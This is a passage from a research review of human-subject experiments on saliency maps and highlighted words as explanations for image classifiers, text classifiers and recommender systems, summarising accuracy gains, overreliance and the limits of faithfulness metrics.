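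Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, proposed this explanation after running the same experiment on three sets of pictures. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed data from about 240 for each set. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Most groups saw saliency maps while studying but not during the test, when a map might have given away the answer. One group saw no maps, and another saw a placebo explanation that marked whatever stood out visually, regardless of the model.

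The first set showed huskies and wolves, and the model told them apart by the background. The second showed leaves from two plant families that laypeople find hard to distinguish. The third showed kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused. In the husky and fox sets, half of the model's answers were wrong, so participants could not succeed just by naming the animal.

The table gives each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps, so 1.10 means the group was right 10% more often.

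| What participants saw while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo explanation | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

In the last test on huskies and wolves, the Grad-CAM group predicted 84.1% of the model's answers, compared with 62.9% for the group without maps. No method helped on foxes. The benefit ranged from large to none even though the task, the type of data and the source of participants were the same each time.

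The ranking of the methods also changed between image sets. Grad-CAM was the most useful method for huskies and wolves. Plain gradients ranked near the bottom on those images but tied for first on leaves. However, the differences among the methods were small on leaves and not statistically significant on foxes.

Colin and colleagues tried to explain the failure on foxes by estimating how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using a measure that approximates human judgements. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped, and the regions in the fox pictures were very similar for every method. This fits the idea that people needed to know what the model had used. But the comparison covers only three sets of pictures, and the husky and fox experiments used different networks, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

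Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, tried to supply the missing information. Their method finds recurring patterns in a network's activity and illustrates each with pieces of pictures that strongly activate it. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary saliency map leaves this puzzling, but the new method showed that the network had responded to "dirt" and to "ski pants", which are common in pictures of people shovelling snow. On a benchmark that used Colin and colleagues' procedure, the method produced significant improvements in two of the three scenarios. Müller reports that such combinations beat plain saliency maps in every study she found, but she cautions that researchers often design these comparisons to show the advantages of a new method.

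### Noticing features without predicting the model

Even when people learn which features matter to a model, they may not be able to predict what it will do. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples, along with whether the network had correctly found the animal, missed it or reported one that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw LRP saliency maps for the examples, but not for the photograph they were asked about.

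Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). The difference only just reached statistical significance and amounts to less than one extra correct answer out of 14. The maps did not make people more confident. They had a much larger effect than they had on accuracy when people were asked which features the network was sensitive to. Features that a map could highlight, such as legs or a tail, made up 83.9% of those mentioned by people with maps and 54.6% by people without.

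Participants also overestimated how often the network was right. They predicted a correct answer 67.3% of the time, but it was correct on only 42.9% of the photographs. Across all groups, their predictions were correct for 79.4% of the animals the network recognised, but for only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of the animals it missed, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give different figures for the errors, 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for missed animals, apparently for the groups with maps. If so, nearly all of the benefit came from photographs that the network got wrong, as we would expect from Müller's pattern. But they caution against drawing conclusions about particular kinds of error, because they did not fully vary the order of the tasks and included no photographs in which the network correctly reported no animal.

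They also noticed that maps were least informative when the network missed an animal. A map of the evidence for "horse" is almost blank if the network found little evidence of a horse, and it does not show what would have changed the network's answer.

### Guessing people's ages

In the experiments so far, people had to predict what a model would do. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) instead asked 1,058 crowd workers to make their own decision, guessing someone's age from a photograph of their face. Some worked alone, some saw a model's guess, and some saw the guess with an Integrated Gradients map.

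Two other groups saw the same model's guesses with faulty maps. One group saw maps from a second model, which the researchers had trained on pictures whose background brightness depended on the person's age, so the maps often highlighted the background. The other group saw placebo maps, which highlighted a random patch near the edge of the picture.

| What participants saw | Average error in years (95% confidence interval) |
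|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 (9.4–10.5) |
| Model's guess | 8.4 (7.8–9.0) |
| Guess and real map | 8.0 (7.5–8.5) |
| Guess and map from the second model | 8.5 (8.0–9.1) |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 (8.1–9.2) |
| Guess from a model introduced as "Pat" | 8.0 (7.6–8.5) |

The model's guesses reduced people's errors, but adding a map made no significant difference. The groups with maps ranked in the order one would expect if map quality mattered, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of one year, so they could have missed a benefit of a few months. Still, the group that saw the model's guesses under the name "Pat", with a picture, did as well as the group with real maps.

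The faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust, which the researchers measured by how closely people followed the model's guesses. People also rated the maps as reasonable and easy to understand, giving the real ones an average of 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71. One participant noticed that the model seemed bad at recognising faces but accepted its guesses because the ages seemed about right.

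Müller suggests that people already know where to look on a face and that the hard part is estimating an age from the wrinkles. The maps also left out the sign of the scores, so participants could not see whether the lines around someone's eyes had raised or lowered the model's guess.

### Faithfulness scores and people's performance

Colin and colleagues measured how faithful each attribution method was with a deletion test, and found no relationship between that score and how useful the method's maps were to people. On both sets of pictures where maps helped, some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful. This suggests that researchers can't rely on deletion scores to choose a method without testing it on people.

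Kares and colleagues had expected Guided Backpropagation, which led on most of their metrics, to do best with people as well, but Grad-CAM did.

The researchers also tested whether, within each method, maps with better scores led to more accurate estimates. For LIME and Guided Backpropagation, maps with better deletion scores did go with more accurate estimates. But LIME maps that scored better on the insertion metric, which is also meant to measure faithfulness, went with less accurate estimates. For Grad-CAM and LIME, people made more accurate estimates with maps that changed more when the researchers slightly disturbed the picture, although such changes worsen a map's robustness score.

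These associations may not be reliable, because the experiment covered only 12 image classes and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between classes. A few classes that were easy to judge for some other reason could have produced a surprising result.

The maps' appearance may also have affected the comparison between methods. Grad-CAM's maps showed colours over a clearly visible photograph, but LIME's showed the photograph only faintly and Guided Backpropagation's did not include it. The original photograph always appeared above the map, but with LIME and Guided Backpropagation participants had to match the two. Grad-CAM's advantage may come partly from avoiding this step.

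For images, then, rankings from computational tests are a poor guide to which method will help people. Even if the methods ranked in the same order for faithfulness on text, the same method might not be the most useful there.

### Gains for factory workers and radiologists

The clearest benefits of saliency explanations in a decision-focused task appeared in two preregistered experiments reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects such as missing components. All of them saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly assigned group also saw a heatmap of suspected defects.

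Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards that workers rejected and the share of faultless boards that they approved. It was 96.3% with heatmaps and 88.6% without. The standard error implies a true gain of between 3 and 12 percentage points. Workers with heatmaps accepted more of the AI's correct predictions (98.6%, compared with 93.5%) and overruled more of its wrong ones (96.9%, compared with 86.4%). They took about five seconds per picture, no longer than workers without heatmaps.

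In the second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without. Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the improvement came entirely from healthy patients. Radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of healthy X-rays with heatmaps and 68% without, calculated from the published averages. But in Sayres and colleagues' study, maps made physicians more likely to find disease in normal images. The direction of the effect on healthy patients can therefore differ even between two medical imaging tasks.

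The radiologists with heatmaps accepted more of the AI's correct predictions but overruled only 50.8% of its wrong ones, compared with 57.7% without heatmaps. They still did better overall because the AI was right about most of the X-rays. Senoner and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to people becoming better at both following correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones. The factory workers improved at both, but the radiologists improved only at following correct predictions.

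### Why these experiments found benefits

Expertise does not seem to explain much of the difference from earlier studies, although most of those tested laypeople. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with crowd workers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 points for the factory workers. Müller's review also includes several expert groups that did not benefit from maps.

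The task is a better explanation. A missing component or a small lesion is easy to overlook, and a heatmap shows people where to check. Long before these experiments, researchers had found that correct highlights help people find targets in visual inspection. Müller expected saliency maps to help with such tasks, but she had to exclude the studies that tested this because they did not separate the benefit of the maps from that of having AI. Senoner and colleagues avoided that problem by giving both groups the same score.

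A claim about location is also easy to check. A factory worker can look at the highlighted spot, compare it with the faultless board and see whether a component is missing, whereas someone who sees a highlighted fox's ear has nothing comparable to check. The accuracy of the highlights also matters more in such a task. Müller cites a visual quality control experiment with simulated explanations in which people did worse with misplaced highlights than with no explanation. In the age-guessing trial, people could ignore a highlight on the wall because they were going to look at the face anyway.

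However, the factory heatmap may have done more than explain the score. It marked suspected defects by showing where a board differed from a faultless one. Senoner and colleagues argue that the heatmap adds no information from the AI's perspective, but it tells workers where the suspected defects are, which the score alone does not. The experiment shows that this information helps people. Researchers could test whether the highlights have to explain the score by adding a group whose highlights come from a separate defect detector.

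The baseline also left room for improvement in the factory and X-ray experiments, where people who saw only the AI's score did worse than the AI would have done alone (95.6% in the factory and 82.2% on the X-rays). They overruled too much good advice, so a display that persuaded them to accept more of it could improve their results even if it explained little. In the age-guessing trial, people who saw the model's guess already did about as well as the model alone, with average errors of 8.4 and 8.5 years, so persuading them to follow it had less potential to help.

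### Which results depend on images

Whether saliency maps help at all, which method helps most and whether people do worse with a misplaced highlight all vary between image tasks, so the use of images cannot explain these differences. The relationship between the model's errors and the benefit also seems to depend on the task, specifically on whether people are checking the model or using its advice. Text experiments with matched tasks and a similar share of wrong answers might well show the same pattern.

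Saliency maps show where the evidence is but not what it is, which should be a less serious problem for text. A highlighted patch of fur could matter for its colour, texture or outline, but a highlighted word shows the reader much of what the model used. Still, if a sentiment model highlights "sick" in a concert review, the reader can't tell whether the model treated the word as negative or positive.

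The layout of the display is more specific to images. Famiglini and colleagues (2024), in a study that Müller covers, found that radiologists diagnosed fractures more accurately with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones, though mainly if they were more experienced. Text is already divided into words, so designers have fewer choices about how detailed to make the highlights. Highlights may also affect people differently in text, because people can take in a photograph at a glance but have to read a text, and may skip the parts that aren't highlighted.

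Image saliency maps and highlighted words in text share other limits. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a saliency map can't mark a photograph's overall contrast or lighting, even if the model depends on it. Similarly, highlighted words can't show that a model's output depended on the length of a review. The map was nearly blank when the network missed a horse, and highlighting words in a contract likewise can't point to a missing clause.

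## Experiments with people using text classifiers

People usually read a text from beginning to end, and highlights can change where they stop. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people reviews with the words behind an AI's answer highlighted. Of the participants who mentioned using the highlights, 27% of those judging beer reviews and 32% of those judging book reviews said they used them to read faster. This saves time if the highlights cover the decisive passage. But some reviews open with praise and end in disappointment, and Bansal and colleagues point out that someone who stops at the highlighted praise will miss the ending.

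A highlighted word also has its own meaning, so readers may assume that the model used it in its ordinary sense. This assumption can be wrong, for example in sentences with negation.

### A negated sentence

Suppose a sentiment model gives "The food was not bad" a 0.70 probability of being positive, and deleting words has these effects (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Probability of positive |
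|---|---|
| The food was not bad | 0.70 |
| The food was bad | 0.05 |
| The food was not | 0.40 |
| The food was | 0.55 |

Deletion scoring gives "not" 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 and "bad" 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Both words count as evidence for a positive review, so a two-colour display would show both in green. This is accurate, because the model gives the sentence a higher score with "bad" than without it, but a reader who sees a green "bad" may think the model has misunderstood the word. Someone skimming a one-colour display will see "not" and "bad" highlighted and probably guess that the model's answer was negative.

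Adding "bad" lowers the probability from 0.55 to 0.05 when "not" is absent but raises it from 0.40 to 0.70 when "not" is present, so a single score for "bad" can't express both effects. The scores from deleting each word on its own also add up to 0.95, although deleting both words lowers the probability by only 0.15. Integrated Gradients would make the scores of all the words add up correctly, but it would still give "bad" only one score.

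Highlighting phrases helps only if they are long enough. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, describe a kitchen tool review that begins "OK but not what I wanted" and complains that the handles "didn't fit comfortably". A small convolutional network labelled the review positive, with a probability of 0.514. LIME, which scores single words, listed "comfortably" and "wanted" among the three strongest pieces of evidence for this label. A version of Grad-CAM that selects phrases of two to four words kept "not what I wanted" together and counted it against the label. But it also counted "comfortably in my hand" in favour, leaving out the preceding "didn't fit".

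### How people misjudge displayed importance

Highlights can mislead people about how much a word mattered, even if the scores behind them are correct. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in different strengths of red. They presented the shading as an explanation of a sentiment classifier and asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. They had actually chosen the shades at random, separately for each participant, so that a word's meaning or length could not predict how dark it was.

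Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 7,400 ratings rather than counting errors, because a given shade has no correct rating. The model estimated a separate curve for each factor that might influence a rating, such as shade or word length, and allowed for some people giving higher ratings than others. If people had responded only to the shade, the curves for the other factors would have been flat.

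The shade had by far the largest effect on ratings, but several other factors also affected them. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that ratings rose because longer words get larger coloured boxes. People also gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative sentiment, which suggests that they mixed up what mattered to the model with what mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, unsure why punctuation would be important.

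Schuff and colleagues ran two more studies. In one, 25 German speakers rated words in German sentences, supposedly from a fact-checking system. The other used English reviews again, but with Integrated Gradients scores from a real sentiment model. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on people's ratings.

| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, Integrated Gradients |
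|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| How late the sentence appeared in the study | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's shade within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Word's sentiment | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes |
| Word's position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

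Only word length mattered in every study. Some of the other differences may be due to chance or to the smaller number of ratings in the later studies (3,750 in German, and 3,000 for ordinary shading in the third). Others may come from the language, since German capitalises all nouns, or from the switch to fact-checking. Of these factors, the size of the coloured area seems the most likely to matter for images too, because a saliency map can mark large or small regions, while capital letters and grammatical role have no counterpart in a photograph.

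The third study also tested two remedies on its 60 participants, who each saw 50 sentences in every type of display. One was a bar chart that removed the effect of word length by giving each word a bar of the same width, with a fixed top and bottom. The other used the statistical model from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and adjusted their shades to compensate. This stopped ratings from changing over the course of the study but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Neither remedy corrected most of the other effects, including that of a word's rank, which Schuff and colleagues had expected bar charts to fix.

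These studies measured only how people perceive highlights. Participants didn't judge reviews or predict a model's answers, so the results don't show how much the distortions would hurt performance on either task.

### Detecting fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowd workers to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had invented the fakes. The AI was a linear support vector machine, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. It classified 87% of the test reviews correctly.

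Each group had 80 participants, and each participant judged 20 reviews. The highlights used shades of blue to mark the ten words with the largest weights, but did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive".

| What participants saw with the review | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| AI's answer | 61.9% |
| AI's answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
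| AI's answer and highlights | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and a statement that it was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

People who saw the review with highlights but without the AI's answer were only slightly more accurate than people who saw the review alone. Adding highlights to the AI's answer raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, a larger gain than heatmaps gave the factory workers who inspected circuit boards.

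Most of this gain seems to come from people following the AI more often. Participants who saw highlights agreed with the AI on 78.7% of the reviews. If they had agreed equally often whether it was right or wrong, they would have judged 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13, or about 71%, of the reviews correctly. They got 72.5%, so the highlights did little to help them tell good advice from bad. Another group saw randomly placed highlights as a placebo, and they agreed with the AI on 73.4% of the reviews, significantly more often than people who saw only its answer. The real highlights were more persuasive than the random ones, but telling people how accurate the AI was worked at least as well.

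Lai and Tan suspected that people needed to learn what the highlights meant. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) therefore began with a tutorial of written guidelines, ten worked examples with highlights, or both. Participants who then judged new reviews without help got about 60% right. All five versions of the tutorial led to better results than no training, but the difference was significant for only two.

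In a second experiment, 480 people took the same tutorial and then received different kinds of help. Highlights in a single colour did not significantly change accuracy. When green marked words associated with genuine reviews and red marked words associated with fakes, accuracy rose from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the AI's answer to these two-colour highlights did not significantly improve accuracy further.

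One reason may be that the two colours largely reveal the AI's answer, since the AI probably considers a review full of dark red words fake. Lai and Tan had left out the direction of the evidence to avoid this. In the later experiment, no group saw the AI's answer without highlights, so the results don't show whether two-coloured highlights are more useful than the answer itself. But the number of colours can make a large difference within text alone, and any comparison with one-coloured saliency maps has to account for that.

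Highlighting a word doesn't explain why it suggests a review is fake. "Chicago," the word in the paper's title, was a sign of a fake because people who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it. Lai and colleagues interviewed 16 engineering students who had tried the tutorials, and all 12 who had seen worked examples were confused about why the words were highlighted.

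### When the AI is no better than the reader

In both fake-review papers, the AI alone would have done better than any of the groups it assisted. Bansal and colleagues noticed the same problem in other studies and designed an experiment in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They selected 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews so that their AI, a variant of BERT called RoBERTa, judged the sentiment of 84% of them correctly. In pilot studies, people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. The experiment also used 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people scored 67%.

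About 100 crowd workers took part in each condition. The baseline group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were mostly LIME highlights. For the LSAT, a researcher wrote short arguments, so those results concern explanations in general and not saliency explanations.

On beer reviews, participants got 82% right on their own, 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when also shown highlights for that answer. In all three tasks, none of the explanations improved accuracy significantly over showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

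The averages combine opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as we would expect if they accepted more of the AI's advice in both cases. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews and became wary of it. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right. Of those who judged book reviews, 30% said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. The explanation is plausible, but the AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set and seven LSAT questions, so a few unusual cases could have produced the difference.

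The researchers also tried to reduce overreliance by highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Replacing LIME's highlights with passages that a researcher had selected didn't significantly improve accuracy either. On beer reviews, though, 70% of participants with these highlights found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

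Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found even stronger signs that people follow the AI whatever the explanation. In one of their tasks, people guessed the true class of a text without seeing it. They saw only the network's answer, its probability and a few words or phrases for and against it. The task used only texts that the network had classified with low confidence. Scores ranged from −1 for a confident wrong guess to 1 for a confident right one. On product reviews with LIME explanations, people averaged 0.50 when the network was right and −0.45 when it was wrong. With randomly chosen words, they averaged 0.53 and −0.43. Because the text was hidden, people had little reason to overrule the network, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much they would rely on it in practice.

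### Predicting and altering a classifier's answers

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also included two AI-focused tasks. In one, people saw the same text with highlights from a well-trained network and a deliberately worse one, and chose the more reasonable network. On product reviews, none of the seven attribution methods did significantly better than random highlights. Students with technical backgrounds judged the scientific abstracts. When both networks were right, phrases chosen by LRP scored 0.24 and random phrases scored −0.16. When both networks were wrong, no method was clearly better than the others.

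This seems to contradict the image studies, in which maps helped most consistently when people were looking for flaws in a model. But in Adebayo and colleagues' image experiments, maps helped people notice when a model depended on a single misleading feature, whereas the worse network for product reviews was undertrained and had not learned to depend on one.

In the other task, people saw only the three strongest words or phrases and guessed which class the network had chosen. LIME scored about 0.7 on both kinds of text, while random words scored less than 0.1. The task shows that LIME selects words that suggest the right class to a reader, but not that people can predict what the network will do with a new text, for which they would have no highlights.

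Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested whether people could predict a classifier's labels on new texts. They used the hotel reviews again and trained two classifiers, BERT and logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight as the support vector machine does. Participants guessed whether the model had labelled a review genuine or fake, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence in its label without changing the writer's opinion of the hotel. The model's confidence updated as they typed. Participants saw highlights after guessing on 20 training reviews, but not on the ten test reviews.

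Some of the groups working with BERT saw highlights from a simpler model. Arora and colleagues had trained a linear classifier to imitate BERT, and it gave the same answer as BERT on 88% of a large set of other hotel reviews. One group saw highlights based on the linear classifier's word weights. Another saw these highlights and a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label.

| Model and help during training | Correct guesses | Test reviews whose label people changed |
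|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no explanation | 53.1% | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression, word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% |
| BERT, no explanation | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| BERT, weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| BERT, weights from the imitation and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, even for logistic regression, which researchers usually consider easy to interpret. But with only about 25 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. For the word weights of the logistic regression, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.1 percentage points to a gain of 6.7. This range includes the 5.6-point gain that Alqaraawi and colleagues found when people used saliency maps to predict an image classifier's output.

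In the editing task, the Integrated Gradients group changed BERT's label on 23.6% of the reviews during training, compared with 15.0% for the group without explanations. This advantage disappeared in the test, which had no highlights. This suggests that people had used the highlights to choose which words to edit without learning much about the model. Only the group with word lists changed significantly more labels in the test than the group without explanations. A word list describes the model's general behavior instead of marking words in one input, so the most useful help in this experiment was not a saliency explanation.

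### How the results compare with those for images

Müller found more benefits on images in AI-focused tasks than in decision-focused ones, but these text experiments do not clearly show the same pattern. The largest gain from highlights came in a decision-focused task, fake-review detection, while people showed no clear improvement at predicting a classifier's answers.

The choice of tasks may explain this. Colin and colleagues' husky-and-wolf classifier followed a single rule that people could learn from a few maps. A fake-review classifier adds up weak evidence from many words, such as "my" and "Chicago", so people who know only some of them can't work out the total. Arora and colleagues chose editing partly because people can do better at it after learning only a few patterns in the model's behavior. A text classifier that relies on one giveaway word would be a fairer comparison with the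 husky-and-wolf classifier.

Overreliance appears with both images and text, but not in every task. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's wrong answers, and so did people judging beer reviews with highlights. Factory workers with heatmaps overruled more of the wrong answers, and people judging book reviews with highlights were also more accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI's mistakes were probably easy to see in these two tasks, because the factory workers could compare each circuit board with a faultless one and most people understood the book reviews without help. How easily people can see the AI's mistakes may therefore matter more than whether the input is an image or a text.

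Highlights also helped more where readers were weak. They added 10.6 points when people could barely beat chance at spotting fakes, and nothing when people could already judge the sentiment of most reviews. But readers' weakness may not be the cause, because the AI was also far better than them at spotting fakes and about as good as them at judging sentiment. People got a third of the LSAT questions wrong, so they had room to improve, but explanations from an equally fallible AI didn't help. This suggests that the gap between the reader and the AI matters more than the difficulty of the task, although the LSAT explanations were written arguments rather than highlights.

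The baselines also differed. Bansal and colleagues showed the AI's confidence to everyone who had its help, while Lai and Tan's baseline group had no information about how reliable the AI was. Highlights may have helped people detect fake reviews partly by making the AI look competent, which made up for the missing information. An experiment could test this by keeping the fake-review task, showing every group the AI's confidence and selecting cases the AI gets right only about half the time.

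The type of model also matters. Lai and colleagues found that people detected fakes better with tutorials and explanations from the linear classifier than with those from BERT, although BERT was more accurate (90.9% compared with 86.3%). Arora and colleagues' participants likewise learned to manipulate BERT best with help from the linear model that imitated it. All of these classifiers are small by current standards. If highlights become less useful as models move further from adding up word weights, people may gain less from highlights on newer classifiers than they did with linear ones.

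## Evidence from recommender systems

A recommender system predicts how much a person will like each of many items, then shows that person the items with the highest predictions. A saliency explanation marks what raised or lowered a prediction. It might weight the person's past purchases, attributes of the item such as a restaurant's price, phrases in other customers' reviews or regions of a product photo. Highlighted phrases and photo regions look like the displays for text and image classifiers, but they explain a prediction for one particular customer. If one person buys shoes for the colour and another for the soles, a faithful explanation has to highlight different parts of the same photo for each of them.

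### Weights on past items

Some recommenders predict a rating from the ratings that the person gave to similar items. Tran, Felfernig and colleagues, in *User Needs for Explanations of Recommendations*, describe a standard formula for this, a weighted average:

predicted rating = Σ (similarity × past rating) / Σ similarity

Suppose a viewer has rated three films that resemble a new one. The formula predicts that she will give the new film 4.13 out of 5. Deleting each past film in turn gives these results (the numbers are invented):

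| Past film | Her rating | Similarity to the new film | Prediction without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.8 | 3.14 | 0.99 |
| B | 4 | 0.4 | 4.18 | −0.05 |
| C | 2 | 0.3 | 4.67 | −0.53 |

A website might tell her "Because you liked A and B". The statement about A is accurate. But she rated B slightly lower than predicted, so B slightly lowered the prediction for the new film. The explanation also leaves out film C, which counted strongly against the new film.

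Even correct weights explain only a film's predicted rating, while the viewer sees a ranked list. If Film A raises the predictions for a dozen similar films by the same amount, it doesn't explain why one of them ranked first.

### Computed explanations and written justifications

"Because you liked A and B" is closer to a justification, since it gives a reason for choosing an item but the system may not have used that reason. Nunes and Jannach (2017), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, found 11 approaches that generate explanations independently of how the system reaches its advice. They warn that such explanations may not reflect the system's actual reasons.

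Many user studies provide little evidence about explanations computed from a model. In *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) collected 165 findings on whether users' traits change the effect of explanations. For 103 of them, the researchers simulated the explanations or did not report how they produced them. Only 21 came from recommenders with explanations built into the model.

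One of Tran and colleagues' prototypes looked for restaurants with the same features as those a participant had picked, then chose one of them at random. The explanation described the restaurant as the "most similar" to an earlier choice, although the system had not ranked the matching restaurants by similarity. Another prototype used the weighted average above with ratings that the researchers had generated at random. Even if its explanation described the calculation correctly, participants could learn nothing from it about what real diners like.

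### Effectiveness and persuasiveness

Whether a film was a good choice depends on the viewer's taste, and she finds out only by watching it. Recommender research therefore separates two effects of an explanation. Persuasiveness is the rise in acceptance that the explanation causes, such as the increase in the share of people who watch the film. Effectiveness is how well the explanation helps people judge whether an item suits them. One way to measure it is to ask for a rating after the explanation and another after the person has tried the item:

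gap = |rating after the explanation − rating after trying the item|

A smaller average gap means a more effective explanation. The absolute value keeps one person's overestimate from cancelling out another's underestimate.

In a hypothetical example, a service recommends a film to two groups of 100 people. In each group, 50 people would enjoy the film. One group sees an enthusiastic explanation.

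| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Watch it and enjoy it | 30 | 35 |
| Watch it and don't enjoy it | 10 | 30 |
| Skip it but would have enjoyed it | 20 | 15 |
| Skip it and would not have enjoyed it | 40 | 20 |
| Share who watch | 40% | 65% |
| Share who choose well | 70% | 55% |

The explanation raises uptake by 25 percentage points, so a streaming service that counted only views would consider it a success, but it also lowers the share of good choices by 15 points. Suppose that everyone who watches the film expects to rate it 4, and that those who enjoy it give it 4 while the others give it 2. The average gap between viewers' expected and actual ratings then grows from 0.5 to 0.92.

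The gap in this example is measured only among people who watched the film, and the explanation affected who watched it. Researchers can avoid this problem by having everyone watch the film, although that takes about two hours per participant.

Nunes and Jannach describe a common measure differently, as the change in a person's score for an item after they see an explanation. Unless the person gave one of the scores after trying the item, this change shows only how far the explanation moved their opinion, not whether the opinion became more accurate.

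### What the reviews found

Nunes and Jannach searched four databases in August 2016 and selected 217 papers on systems that give advice. Most of the systems were knowledge-based, including the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, and only about a quarter used machine learning. The reviewers recorded each paper's conclusions without checking them or pooling effect sizes. The user studies were often small, with a median of 54 participants.

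The conclusions differed most on effectiveness. Six styles of explanation, including one based on tags, were more effective than giving no explanation in at least one study, but other studies found no difference. For trust and satisfaction, most findings were positive and none were negative. Explanations mostly slowed people down, and they were persuasive mainly when they mentioned other people, for example by showing peers' ratings.

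Nunes and Jannach suspect that some of the disagreement comes from differences in the systems' accuracy and in the application. In a robotics study they reviewed, explanations improved people's decisions only when the robot's ability was low. In another study, Ehrlich and colleagues found no overall effect, but closer analysis showed that explanations helped when the system's recommendations included the correct one and not when it was missing. These results resemble the split in image studies, where saliency maps helped people check a model mostly when it was wrong and helped them decide about a picture only when it was right. But in both tasks, the quality of the advice didn't depend on anyone's taste, so the results don't show that the pattern holds for films or restaurants.

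Tintarev and Masthoff's study of camera recommendations, also in the review, is more informative about taste. Participants were more satisfied when the explanation mentioned features that mattered to them, but explanations with features chosen without regard to the individual were more effective. So satisfaction ratings can favor the less effective explanation, much as trust and performance diverged in the image experiments.

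Wardatzky and colleagues examined who takes part in research on recommender system explanations, surveying 158 user studies from 124 papers published from 2017 to 2022. Average ages were mostly between 20 and 40, and most participants whose education was reported had a university degree or were studying for one. Of the roughly 7,600 participants whose country the reviewers could identify, about 3,400 lived in the United States and 967 in Japan, the second most common country.

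There is little evidence on whether users' traits change the effect of explanations. Most studies recorded age and gender, but few tested whether either made a difference. Researchers tested personality more often. Need for cognition, meaning how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, usually made no difference. Across all traits, half of the findings on trust showed an effect, as did half of those on transparency.

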